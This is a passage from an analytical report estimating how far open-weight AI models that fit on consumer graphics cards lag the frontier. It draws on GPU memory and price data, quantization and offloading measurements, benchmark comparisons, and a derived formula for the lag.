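| June | US | $4,299 (median) |
| Early September | US | $5,199 (lowest) |
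| September 11 | Germany | Over €5,200 (lowest) |
| September 14 | US | About $6,500 to $9,500, from third-party sellers only |
| November 1 | Germany | Over €8,000 |

The gaming card's launch price in Germany was €2,330. At €8,000, it costs €250 per gigabyte of memory. The professional card has three times the memory and costs about $167 per gigabyte even at its new list price, so the gaming card has lost its price advantage for people who mainly want memory.

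In October, *NVIDIA May Scrap RTX 5090 Production To Feed Surging AI Demand* (Lilly, 2026) described an industry rumor that Nvidia was ending RTX 5090 production to save the processors for professional cards. The RTX 5090 then disappeared from Nvidia's US store. Jeff Fisher, who runs Nvidia's gaming card business, denied the rumor but acknowledged that supply was tight (Lilly, 2026, *Is The GeForce RTX 5090 Really Discontinued?*). By the end of the month, the RTX 5080 had also disappeared from the store. *RTX 5080 Vanishes From Nvidia's Store as Prices Hit $2,000* (CriticalPixel, 2026) reported that Nvidia again said the card was still available but in short supply. Both cards were back on the site by November 1, but nobody could buy them there.

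At those prices, $2,000 bought a card with 16 GB in October 2026. In January 2025, the same sum bought 32 GB if the buyer could find an RTX 5090 at list price. The amount of memory that a fixed budget buys has therefore fallen recently. The fall may be temporary, since card prices also rose far above list during the cryptocurrency boom of 2021 and came down in 2022. By the end of November, prices were dropping again, according to Schilling's article *GeForce RTX 5090* on the German site Hardwareluxx.

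Information about upcoming cards is largely rumor. WinFuture reported a rumor that Nvidia will release a 24 GB version of the RTX 5080 in December 2026 or January 2027, which would help people with less money but leave the maximum at 32 GB. Nvidia has announced no date for the next generation. TechRadar's *Nvidia's RTX 6000 GPUs rumored for 2028, not next year* reports that Kopite7kimi, a well-known leaker, expects it in 2028, later than Nvidia had supposedly planned. TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 5090 GPU prices skyrocket to $9,000* reports a competing rumor of a 2027 launch.

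If the leaker is right, the new top card will arrive in early 2028 with sixteen 3 GB chips. That would give it 48 GB, double the RTX 3090's memory after about seven and a half years. It would hold about 70 billion parameters instead of 40 billion, by Epoch AI's budget for a short chat. Going from 32 to 48 GB is worth two months of progress if density doubles every 3.5 months, but about nine months, which is no longer negligible, if density doubles only every 16 months, as the slower estimate from training compute implies.

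### The cards people own

Few people own the top card. The best public data come from Valve's PC game store, Steam, which surveys the hardware of users who agree to take part. HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026) gives the survey's shares for November 2026. The last two columns of the table use the same memory budget as before, with four-bit weights and the cache design of Qwen3.8-27B.

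| Card memory | Share of surveyed systems | Parameters with a 20,000-token history | Parameters with a 100,000-token history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | 35% | 8 billion | None |
| 12 GB | 21% | 16 billion | 6 billion |
| 16 GB | 17% | 23 billion | 14 billion |
| 24 GB | 2.3% | 38 billion | 28 billion |

The last column is too pessimistic for the smaller cards, because small models usually need less cache per token. But an agent on the most common size of card still has to use a model with well under 10 billion parameters or rely on offloading. Offloading would help most owners only a little, because the typical surveyed computer has only 16 or 32 GB of ordinary memory. Qwen3.8-27B, at 17 GB, does not fit on a 16 GB card, and probably only a few percent of Steam users can run it entirely in VRAM. Still, 2.3% of the 132 million monthly users Valve counted in 2021 is about three million.

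The survey is a poor guide to changes from month to month. In July it showed 16 GB as the most common size, at 25.9% against 25.3% for 8 GB, but Lilly (2026) warned in *Why Steam's 16GB VRAM Milestone Tells Only Part Of The GPU Story* that this might be an anomaly in the data. In November alone, the share of 16 GB cards dropped by more than 9 percentage points. The survey's list of card models shows no such shift, and TechPowerUp's *Steam Hardware Survey* suggests that a bug in reading the amount of VRAM may be responsible.

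Data on individual card models are more stable, and they suggest that memory is growing slowly. The most common card in November was the RTX 5070, from 2025, with 3.68% of systems, followed by the RTX 3060, from 2021, with 3.57%. The RTX 5070 has 12 GB, as does the usual version of the RTX 3060. A forecast can reasonably assume that the best consumer card will have 32 GB for the next year or two, but it should assume 8 to 16 GB when estimating what most owners of gaming computers can run.

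### Home computers with shared memory

Some home computers avoid the graphics card's memory limit by letting the main and graphics processors share one large memory. Apple's Macs work this way, as do machines built around an AMD processor and Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI work. The table compares them with an RTX 5090. The last column shows how fast each could run Qwen3.8-27B without shortcuts, given its bandwidth (the rate at which the processor can read memory).

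| Hardware | Memory | Bandwidth | Launch price | Tokens per second, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 5090 (card only) | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | $1,999 | 105 |
| Framework Desktop with AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | 128 GB | 256 GB/s | $1,999 | 15 |
| Nvidia DGX Spark | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | $3,999 | 16 |
| Apple MacBook Pro with M4 Max | 128 GB | 546 GB/s | $4,699 | 32 |
| Apple Mac Studio with M3 Ultra | 512 GB | 819 GB/s | $9,499 | 48 |

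These are prices from 2024 and 2025. Ordinary memory has become more expensive several times in 2026, so buyers may now pay more.

A computer with 128 GB of shared memory can hold a model of about 200 billion parameters at four bits. On a DGX Spark, a dense model of that size would generate only two or three tokens a second, while a mixture-of-experts model with 10 billion active parameters could reach about 50. Shared-memory machines are thus best for large mixture-of-experts models, and graphics cards for dense models that fit in VRAM. Most shared-memory machines are also slow to process the long files and tool results that agents take in. This work depends more on computing power than on bandwidth, and these machines have much less computing power than an RTX 5090.

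Counting shared-memory computers raises the ceiling by a factor of four, or 16 for the most expensive Mac, but does not clearly make it rise faster. Apple's largest desktop memory grew from 128 GB in 2022 to 512 GB in 2025, at a price few households would pay. *The Hardware Stood Still*, an AI-drafted newsletter article, relays a comparison of Apple's laptops by Clement Delangue, who heads the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The top MacBook Pro had 128 GB in both May 2024 and May 2026, but the score of the best open-weight model that fits on it rose from 10 to 47 on a widely used benchmark. Delangue calls this more than twice as fast as Moore's Law, the rule that chips double in power about every two years. That comparison means little, because benchmark points do not measure computing power. But since the laptop's memory did not change, extra memory cannot explain any of the improvement.

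## Engineering measurements of fitting larger models into the same memory

Memory on top gaming cards has grown slowly, but engineers have found three main ways to run a larger model on the same card: storing each parameter in fewer bits, keeping part of the model in the computer's ordinary memory, and shrinking the KV cache. Capability density counts only parameters, so these gains come on top of the density trend. The main question for a projection is how much of each gain is still available.

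### Fewer bits per parameter

A quantized model stores its parameters in small blocks. Each parameter becomes one value from a short list, and each block has a scaling factor that converts the values back to roughly the original numbers. Four bits per parameter allow 16 values, three allow eight, and two allow four.

The table shows how many parameters fit on a 32 GB card alongside a 100,000-token history stored using Qwen3.8-27B's cache design. The assumed overhead for scaling factors is about 0.3 bits per parameter at every width below 16 bits, based on Epoch AI's figure of 0.54 bytes per parameter for four-bit models.

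| Bits per parameter | Bytes including scaling factors | Parameters on a 32 GB card |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.00 | 12 billion |
| 8 | 1.04 | 22 billion |
| 4 | 0.54 | 43 billion |
| 3 | 0.42 | 56 billion |
| 2 | 0.29 | 80 billion |

Agents usually score about as well with four-bit models as with 16-bit ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) compared four coding models with 7 to 32 billion parameters at both precisions. The agents could run and revise their programs up to five times per problem. Quantization made the model files about 3.4 times smaller, and no model lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy. The largest drop was in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, from 13.9% to about 11%. Since no model solved more than 14% of these hard problems, the test could easily have missed a real loss of two or three points.

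Quantization can also change how an agent works without changing its score much. At 16 bits, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 17 problems without running its code first and 10 with the help of test runs. With one quantization method, it solved none without running its code first and 25 with the help of test runs.

*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemma-4-31B on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools to help a simulated customer. Going from 16 bits to four hardly changed the model's score on telecom tasks (66.7% to 65.4%), but the share of its tool calls that named a tool it did not have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. The benchmark ends an attempt only after ten failed calls, so the agent usually had time to recover. When recalculated with a limit of two failed calls, the four-bit version's score was 16.7 points below the 16-bit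 version's.

Quantization can therefore lower per-step reliability without lowering the score, which is dangerous where a wrong step is hard to undo. The effect depends on the model. Qwen3.6-27B rarely called a tool it didn't have at 16 bits, and did so only slightly more often at four bits. This error also has a simple remedy. When the software reminded the model which tools it had after each failed call, the four-bit Gemma scored 71.3%, more than the 16-bit version without reminders.

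Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *QuantClaw*, tested six models on 104 tasks for a general-purpose agent. At four-bit precision, the models whose scores fell lost between 1.6% and 5.3%. The researchers concluded that larger models lose less, but the trend was inconsistent. A model with 9 billion parameters lost 3.7%, while one with 30 billion had the largest loss, 5.3%. Coding and command-line work, both common jobs for agents on home computers, were among the tasks most sensitive to the lower precision.

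Small tests of this kind can easily mislead. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (Hu, 2026) compared how well 8-bit and 4-bit models recovered from temporary tool failures. For Qwen2.5-7B, the result ranged from a 50-point advantage for the 4-bit model to a 35-point advantage for the 8-bit model, depending on the wording of the prompt.

The losses are clear below three bits. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (Prejzner, 2026) tested three Polish-language models on an RTX 4090 with 67 tasks, most of which required a chain of tool calls.

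| Model | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik, 11 billion parameters | 81% | 54% | 72% | 4% |
| Bielik-Minitron, 7 billion | 45% | 51% | 46% | 15% |
| Llama-PLLuM, 8 billion | 19% | 22% | 22% | 1% |

The largest model's drop in performance at four bits may be due to chance, since it was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. At two bits, performance collapsed in all three models, and the 11-billion-parameter model often made up an answer at the first step without calling any tool. However, all three models had between 7 and 11 billion parameters, and Prejzner used one family of quantization methods, so larger models or better methods might keep their performance at lower precision than these did.

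### How low precision can go

These tests used models compressed after training. A model loses less quality at low precision if its developer simulates the rounding during training, because the parameters can then adjust to it. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this for most of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model with 284 billion parameters, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). In the official release, the experts, which the model uses selectively, have four-bit parameters. The September 2026 successor also has four-bit experts, according to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*.

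Whether a developer should go lower depends on how much each parameter is still worth. *QuEST* (2025) puts this into a loss curve like the one behind the densing law:

L = A(N × eff(P))^(−α) + BD^(−β) + E

N is again the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains however large both become. P is the number of bits per parameter, and eff(P) is the value of a P-bit parameter as a fraction of a full-precision one. In a fixed amount of memory, N is inversely proportional to P, so the best precision is the one with the highest eff(P) / P. Going from four bits to two helps only if a two-bit parameter is worth more than half as much as a four-bit one.

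Experiments with low-precision training suggest that four bits per parameter and slightly fewer give similar results for the same memory. *QuEST* trained models stably with as little as one bit, but four bits gave the best trade-off, slightly ahead of three. *ParetoQ* (2025) found that two-bit, three-bit and ternary models (whose parameters have three possible values) were about equal at the same memory use and often better than four-bit ones, while one-bit models were clearly worse. *QuEST* also used low precision for intermediate results, which may explain part of the disagreement.

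Both results imply that quantizing below four bits to fit a larger model adds little capability. A 32 GB card can hold 80 billion parameters at two bits or 43 billion at four bits, but the larger model may perform only slightly better.

Heavy training also limits how far a model can be compressed. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, found that compressing a finished model does more damage the more text it was trained on, and that eventually more training makes the compressed model worse. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reached a similar conclusion by compressing copies of the same models saved at different points in training. According to *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025), training at low precision from the start doesn't remove the problem, although larger models and those trained at higher precision can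 be trained on more data before it becomes harmful.

This works against the density trend. Developers raised density largely by training small models on more text, so denser models should tolerate less compression. Four bits per parameter still seems safe for current models of about 27 billion parameters, judging by the results of Qwen3.6-27B, but a projection shouldn't assume another halving of precision. Going from 16 bits to four took two halvings, and only two more are possible even in theory, because they would bring each parameter down to a single bit.

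### Keeping experts in ordinary memory

Offloading can give access to far more parameters than quantization can, but it works well only for mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a component called the router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Flash picks 6 of 256 in each of its 43 layers. All the experts together take up about 140 GB, but a single token needs only

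140 GB × 6 / 256 ≈ 3.3 GB

The graphics card holds the parts that every token uses, and the experts stay in ordinary memory. Reading them is the slowest step, so the speed limit is

tokens per second = memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

*FreeToken* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured an effective memory bandwidth of 54 GB/s on a gaming desktop, which limits generation to about 16 tokens a second. A dense model with 284 billion parameters would take over two seconds per token, because it would have to read more than 120 GB from ordinary memory each time.

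In an August 2026 post on X, shared by Hesam (2026), Yuchen Jin wrote that a gaming PC with an RTX 5090 ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash at about 24 tokens a second. Jin contrasted this with about 2 tokens a second for Llama 3 70B, a dense model, on an RTX 4090 in 2024. The older figure agrees with the formula, since about 18 GB of Llama 3 70B would not fit on the RTX 4090, which limits the speed to roughly three tokens a second at the same bandwidth.

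The newer figure is above the limit of 16 tokens a second, but there is good evidence for it. Yang and colleagues measured 22 to 25 tokens a second with FreeToken, their program for running such models on home hardware. FreeToken keeps copies of recently used experts in spare VRAM, which helps because successive tokens often need the same ones. The RTX 5090 had room for only 11% of the experts, but the expert needed was already in VRAM 61% of the time. That leaves about 1.3 GB per token to read from ordinary memory and raises the limit on the desktop to about 42 tokens a second. The measured speed is lower because the formula leaves out the card's work and its coordination with the processor.

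"Gaming PC" needs some qualification. The 22 to 25 tokens come from a rented server with an RTX 5090, which the researchers restricted to eight processor threads to imitate a home computer. A real desktop was only 4% slower than the server, although that comparison appears to have used a smaller model. The desktop also had 192 GiB of ordinary memory, far more than a typical gaming computer. InfoQ's *FreeToken Unlocks Frontier MoE Inference on Consumer Hardware via Dynamic Co-Execution* (2026) reports that some users dispute whether the comparison with rival programs was fair. That dispute affects FreeToken's advantage over its rivals, not its measured speed.

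More people could reproduce another result, in which a laptop with an 8 GB graphics card and 32 GB of ordinary memory ran a four-bit version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at 39 tokens a second. The model has 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. Under the memory budget used earlier, an 8 GB card alone holds about 8 billion parameters.

Agents lose some of this speed when they read. Together, the thousands of tokens in a long file or tool result need nearly all the experts, so the software has to move almost the whole 140 GB to the card. According to Yang and colleagues, each transfer adds about two seconds on an RTX 5090 and five on an RTX 4090, and very long inputs need several passes. Agent software often deletes old tool results from the history, which can force the model to process much of the remaining text again. FreeToken saves the model's state at points where such deletions usually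 begin. Its longest wait for a first token was under 44 seconds, while each competing program took more than 150 seconds at least once.

Reading experts from the computer's solid-state drive is much slower than reading them from ordinary memory. A fast drive reads about 7 GB/s, enough for only two tokens a second with DeepSeek-V4-Flash if no experts are already in memory. *DeepInfer-Mac* (2026) nevertheless describes running that model's larger successor on a MacBook Air with 24 GB of memory by reading experts from the drive and keeping the most useful ones in memory. Offloading therefore has no sharp limit on model size, but larger models become too slow for agents well before they become impossible to run.

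### Shrinking the cache

Most layers of a hybrid model such as Qwen3.8-27B use linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size state and updates it with each token. The state cannot preserve every detail of a long text, so the remaining layers use ordinary attention, which can look up earlier tokens exactly. The table compares Qwen3.8-27B's cache with that of a hypothetical version with ordinary attention in all 64 layers. The table leaves out the fixed-size state and any scaling factors.

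| Design and precision | Cache per token | 100,000 tokens | 256,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention in all layers, 16 bits | 262,144 bytes | 24.4 GiB | 62.5 GiB |
| Actual hybrid, 16 bits | 65,536 bytes | 6.1 GiB | 15.6 GiB |
| Actual hybrid, 8 bits | 32,768 bytes | 3.1 GiB | 7.8 GiB |
| Actual hybrid, 4 bits | 16,384 bytes | 1.5 GiB | 3.9 GiB |

With a 4-bit cache, the full 256,000-token window that Qwen used in its coding tests just fits on a 24 GB card beside the model's 17 GB of weights. 88plug's *Qwen3.6 27B W4A16*, the page for a compressed version of the preceding model, states that a window of this length fits on a 24 GB card even with an 8-bit cache. An 8-bit cache would leave only about 16 GiB for the weights and everything else.

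Storing the cache in four bits also appears to be safe. *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs* (2026) tested whether hybrid models could find a code hidden in a text of up to 16,000 tokens. A model with 4 billion parameters always found it with a four-bit cache and missed it 6% to 8% of the time with a two-bit one. On a long reasoning test, the four-bit cache did not measurably reduce accuracy, which was 60%. But storing the fixed-size state in eight bits reduced accuracy to 35%, because the model rewrites the state at every token and the rounding errors build up. The state does not grow with the text, so keeping it at higher precision takes little extra memory.

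Results for models with ordinary attention are similar. *Interface-Aware KV Cache Quantization for Dense On-Chip NVM in Long-Context LLM Decoding* (2026) tested four-bit caches in three models on long-text tasks. The average score fell by more than two points in only one case, a 4.2-point loss in a model with 8 billion parameters. Using two bits would shrink the cache about sixfold, but when Shao, Huang and colleagues tested an established two-bit method on four models in *FlagRot* (2026), three lost accuracy. Their own method recovered 0.4 to 1.9 points on one set of long-text tasks.

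Cache compression also speeds up servers. *UltraQuant* (2026), which developed a four-bit cache for agents, found the largest speedups when one machine served many long conversations at once. A home user running a single agent is unlikely to get the same speedup and benefits mainly from the freed memory.

Developers can shrink the cache further by changing the model itself. The DeepSeek-V4 models merge the records of neighboring tokens into single entries. At a million tokens, their cache is about 2% of the size that a common attention design would need. Such changes would save little memory on a consumer card with a history of 100,000 tokens, because Qwen3.8-27B's cache already takes up only 1.5 GiB at four bits.

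### Converting the gains into density doublings

A change that doubles the number of parameters on a card raises effective size as much as one doubling of density, provided the added parameters are as useful as the others. The number of doublings is therefore at most

log2(parameters after the change / parameters before it)

The table applies this to a 32 GB card with a 100,000-token history. The last column shows how long density growth would take to produce the same gain, assuming density doubles every 3.5 months.

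| Change | Parameters before | Parameters after | Doublings, at most | Months of density growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights from 16 to 4 bits | 12 billion | 43 billion | 1.9 | 6.6 |
| Ordinary to hybrid attention | 7 billion | 43 billion | 2.7 | 9.4 |
| Cache from 16 to 4 bits | 43 billion | 52 billion | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Weights from 4 to 3 bits | 43 billion | 56 billion | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Weights from 4 to 2 bits | 43 billion | 80 billion | 0.9 | 3.1 |
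| Offloading DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43 billion | 284 billion | 2.7 | 9.5 |

Several of these figures are high estimates. The estimated gain from hybrid attention is too high because a model with 7 billion parameters would normally have a smaller cache than the calculation assumes. The gain from two-bit weights could be close to zero, for the reasons above. The gain from compressing the cache depends on the task, since reducing the cache from 16 to 4 bits is worth a doubling with a history of 256,000 tokens.

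The offloading figure is the most doubtful, because it counts all 284 billion parameters as dense. A common rule of thumb, which has little theory behind it, estimates the equivalent dense size as the square root of total times active parameters. With 13 billion active parameters, DeepSeek-V4-Flash would be comparable to a 61-billion-parameter dense model, a gain of only half a doubling. DeepSeek's own comparison also suggests that extra experts help some abilities more than others. With more time to reason, V4-Flash matched the 1.6-trillion-parameter V4-Pro on reasoning tasks, but it scored lower on knowledge and on the hardest agent tasks.

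Users of current models already have four-bit weights and hybrid attention, the two largest gains that don't need extra memory. Neither gain can be repeated on the same scale. Three-bit weights and a four-bit cache would raise the number of parameters that fit on the card from 43 to 68 billion, or two-thirds of a doubling. That equals a little over two months of progress at the densing law's rate, or about ten months if density doubles only every 16 months. Removing the cache entirely would add less than another tenth of a doubling.

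Offloading also provides mostly a one-time gain, but it can improve further as ordinary memory gets larger and faster, or as developers build models that use a smaller share of their experts. Those improvements will probably come slowly, since memory is expensive and the model still has to read experts from it for each token. Of the sources of gains here, only better training has produced repeated doublings. A projection should therefore add the remaining savings from compression as a one-time gain of at most about two-thirds of a doubling and leave the growth rate unchanged.

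## Observed lag, and what the two trends imply for it

Growing density improves both frontier models and the models that run on a home computer, so how far the home models lag depends on which group gains more. Researchers have measured this lag from benchmark scores, and it can also be derived from the trends in density, card memory and frontier model size.

### Epoch AI's regression

The estimate of 6 to 12 months comes from a regression that Epoch AI published in August 2025. Epoch AI searched two leaderboards for the best open-weight models that fit its memory budget and collected their scores, preferring independent tests to developers' own figures.

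For each of four measures, Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the scores of the best small models by release date and another to the scores of the best models of any size. The lag is the average time between the two lines.

| Measure | What it is based on | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of the MMLU test of academic knowledge | 7.3 months |
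| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Several benchmarks combined | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena | Users' votes between two models' answers | 12.4 months |

None of these is a pure agentic test. The first three are closely related, because the index includes both GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. The longest lag is on LM Arena, where users ask their own questions, which developers cannot train on in advance.

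Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, covered open models of any size and found them 4 to 6 months behind on nine public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. If that difference of about four months also applies to small models, a 7-month lag on a public benchmark would be about 11 months in practice.

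On LM Arena, small models gained 125 points a year and frontier models 80, which suggests that small models were catching up. If both trends had continued, the lag would have shrunk by almost seven months a year and disappeared in 2026. It did not disappear. Epoch AI's data suggest that the small models' slope was steep partly because they started late and were still very weak in 2023. Between June 2024 and July 2025, the best small model's score rose by 96 points, from 1,286 to 1,382, while the best frontier score rose by 115, from 1,343 to 1,458. A comparison of two dates is noisy, but this one shows no sign that small models were still catching up.

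### Measurements from 2026

Epoch AI does not appear to have repeated the regression for small models, but it has updated its figures for open-weight models of any size. These figures set a lower limit on the lag for a consumer card, which can only run open-weight models. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had been four months behind on average since January, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

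Four months is a low estimate of the lag, because Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up unless the closed model was significantly better. The lag is six months if the open model must have the higher score. The average difference between open and closed models was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the frontier, which has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists similar lags on more specialized tests, with 6 to 7 months in cyber capabilities and about 7 months in reasoning about furniture assembly.

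The ECI data also cover some models small enough to run on a consumer GPU. The table compares each of five such models with the first frontier model to score at least as high.

| Small model | Released | ECI | First frontier model at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | June 2024 | 122.4 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 15 months |
| Phi-4 (15 billion parameters) | December 2024 | 131.0 | o1-mini, September 2024 | 3 months |
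| Magistral Small (24 billion) | June 2025 | 134.2 | o1-mini, September 2024 | 9 months |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 136.8 | o1, December 2024 | 8 months |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | April 2026 | 145.0 | o3, April 2025 | 12 months |

These lags are too noisy to establish a trend. The frontier advances in jumps, and several strong small models from 2025 have no ECI score. The scores are also uncertain. The 90% confidence interval for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is consistent with a lag of 8 to 16 months.

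The Artificial Analysis index gives shorter lags. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reports that by April 2026, eight months after GPT-5's release, Qwen3.5-27B had matched GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting. The smaller model scored higher on the agentic tests, 55 to 46, but did much worse on factual knowledge.

Its successor, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 52 on the index in August, one point below GLM-5.2, an open model with 753 billion parameters (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a tracker by yaroslavvb, matches GLM-5.2 with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from March 2026. That puts Qwen3.8-27B five or six months behind the frontier. The leading model that summer, Claude Opus 5, scored 61, according to the newsletter *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*.

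Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on command-line tasks, allows a more direct comparison. Qwen reports a score of 73.0 for Qwen3.8-27B and 78.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out six months earlier. The small model is therefore more than six months behind on this test. Qwen also reports scores on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, of 61.7 for its model and 53.4 for Claude. These two scores are not comparable, because Qwen took the Claude figure from Anthropic and ran its own model after correcting faulty tasks.

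Qwen3.8-27B is still close to the best model that fits in 32 GB. In December 2026, it was only slightly behind the two newer models that shared first place in Artificial Analysis' *小型开放权重 AI 模型比较(4B-40B)*, a ranking of open-weight models with 4 to 40 billion parameters. Nvidia ran a four-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B on an RTX 5090 at 131 tokens a second by predicting several tokens at once.

The lag seems to be longer on long tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on narrow cyber tasks. On longer simulated attacks, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. Small models can be much further behind. In Vending-Bench 2, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. Qwen 3.5 Flash's result was $463, compared with $16,843 for the best model tested, according to Epoch AI's *Qwen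 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)*.

These differences matter for policy. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concluded that any frontier capability would probably be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. The evidence supports this for answering questions and for some short agentic tasks, but much less for long ones.

### Deriving the lag

The trends in density and size give a second estimate. Assume for now that all models released at the same time have the same density. The best model on a card today then matches a frontier model from L months ago if their effective sizes are equal:

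density today × N_card = density L months ago × frontier size L months ago

N_card is the number of parameters that fit on the card today. The calculation also uses N_frontier, the size of today's frontier models, and three doubling times in months: d for density, f for the size of frontier models and c for the capacity of consumer cards.

First, count how many times N_card has to double to reach N_frontier. That number is log2(N_frontier / N_card). Then look back in time. For every month, density was lower by 1/d of a doubling and frontier models were smaller by 1/f of a doubling. Each month of lag therefore makes up 1/d + 1/f doublings of the size difference, and the lag is the number of months needed to make up all of it:

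L = log2(N_frontier / N_card) / (1/d + 1/f)

As an illustration, suppose frontier models have 1 trillion parameters and double in size every 12 months. The card holds 40 billion parameters. Density doubles every 3.5 months, as in the journal version of the densing law, and card capacity every 125 months, as Nvidia's top card did between 2020 and 2025. One trillion is 25 times 40 billion, or 4.64 doublings, so

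L = 4.64 / (0.286 + 0.083) ≈ 12.6 months

The lag changes over time because the size difference does. Every month, frontier growth adds 1/f of a doubling to the difference and card growth removes 1/c. Dividing by the same denominator converts this into months of lag:

change in L per month = (1/f − 1/c) / (1/d + 1/f) = (0.083 − 0.008) / 0.369 ≈ 0.20

The lag thus grows by about 2.4 months a year. If density doubles only every 7 months, the lag is about 20.5 months and grows by about 4 months a year.

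Home models keep improving even as the lag grows. They cover 9.6 months of frontier progress every year in the first case and 8 months in the second.

With the first set of numbers, the formula also implies that doubling a card's capacity shortens the lag by 2.7 months. An 8 GB card that holds 8 billion parameters is six months further behind, with a lag of almost 19 months.

### When the lag shrinks, holds or grows

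The density doubling time appears only in the denominator of both formulas. Faster density growth shortens the lag, because small models need less time to make up a given difference in size. But density gains that reach large and small models equally don't reduce the difference in size itself. As long as frontier models grow faster than card memory, that difference widens and the lag grows, however fast density rises.

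The lag holds steady if frontier models and cards grow at the same rate. If frontier models grow faster, small models need another advantage to keep the lag from growing. In the first example, the size difference widens by 0.9 doublings a year. Small models could offset this if their density doubled every 2.8 months while large models' density doubled every 3.5 months. If small models' density doubled any faster, the lag would shrink.

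Faster density growth for all models can also shrink the lag, but only while that growth keeps accelerating. To hold the lag at 12.6 months, the density doubling time would have to fall from 3.5 to about 2.8 months within a year and then keep falling. A single speed-up would shorten the lag once, and then the lag would start to lengthen again.

If frontier models stopped growing, the lag would still rise for another 16 months, to about 16 months. This is because a home computer with a lag of 12.6 months is catching up with models from a year ago, and those released since then are larger. The lag would then shrink by about a third of a month per year, because only cards would still be growing.

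The same reasoning applies if frontier developers keep making their models larger but gain less from the added size. The relevant growth is in useful parameters, and adding experts to a mixture-of-experts model may increase its total parameter count much faster than its capability.

### Reconciling the formula with the observed lag

The illustrative lag of 12.6 months is close to the LM Arena result but longer than the 6 to 7 months on the other three measures. One explanation is that small models are denser than the largest ones, which Xiao and colleagues considered undertrained. If small models are denser by g doublings, that advantage makes up part of the size difference:

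L = (log2(N_frontier / N_card) − g) / (1/d + 1/f)

Here d is the density doubling time of large models. The table shows how many times as dense small models would have to be for the formula to match each observed lag, with the example's other assumptions unchanged.

| Observed lag | If density doubles every 3.5 months | If density doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12.4 months (LM Arena) | 1.0 times | 3.6 times |
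| 7.4 months (GPQA-Diamond) | 3.8 times | 7.8 times |
| 6.3 months (Artificial Analysis index) | 5.0 times | 9.3 times |

Most of these factors are plausible. In the April 2026 comparison by Artificial Analysis, Qwen3.5-27B scored the same as a 122-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model from the same family. The smaller model was therefore about 4.5 times as dense, counting all parameters. With that advantage, the formula gives a lag of 6.7 months if density doubles every 3.5 months and 10.9 months if it doubles every 7 months. Both are within Epoch AI's range, so the observed lag is not enough to determine how fast density grows.

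The match could have other causes, though, such as tuning to benchmarks, which may account for some of the extra density. Tuning would shorten the measured lag without making small models better agents. If density doubles every 3.5 months, the four-month difference between public and private tests equals a factor of 2.8 in density, which is most of the factor of 3.8 needed to explain the GPQA-Diamond result.

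Large mixture-of-experts models may also be effectively smaller than their total size suggests. Willison notes that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 has 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. By the rough rule from the previous section (the square root of total times active parameters), it would be comparable to a dense model with about 180 billion parameters. Using that figure for the frontier reduces the lag from 12.6 months to about six, even if small models have no density advantage. The same rule would account for most of the difference between the two Qwen3.5 models, so the two corrections should not be added together.

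A correction in the other direction is needed because the formula assumes that developers of open-weight models are as advanced as the leading closed labs, when the best open models of any size are four to six months behind. Part of the lag on a consumer card is therefore not due to limited memory. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was 12 months behind on the ECI, and its size seems to account for only about half of that lag.

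Epoch AI attributes the short lag partly to distillation, which the formula doesn't represent well. A small model that learns from a frontier model's answers can gain more when the frontier model improves, whatever caused the improvement. Larger frontier models would then also raise the density of small ones, and the lag would grow more slowly than in the example. To hold the lag steady, distillation would have to give small models nearly one more doubling of density each year than large models gain.

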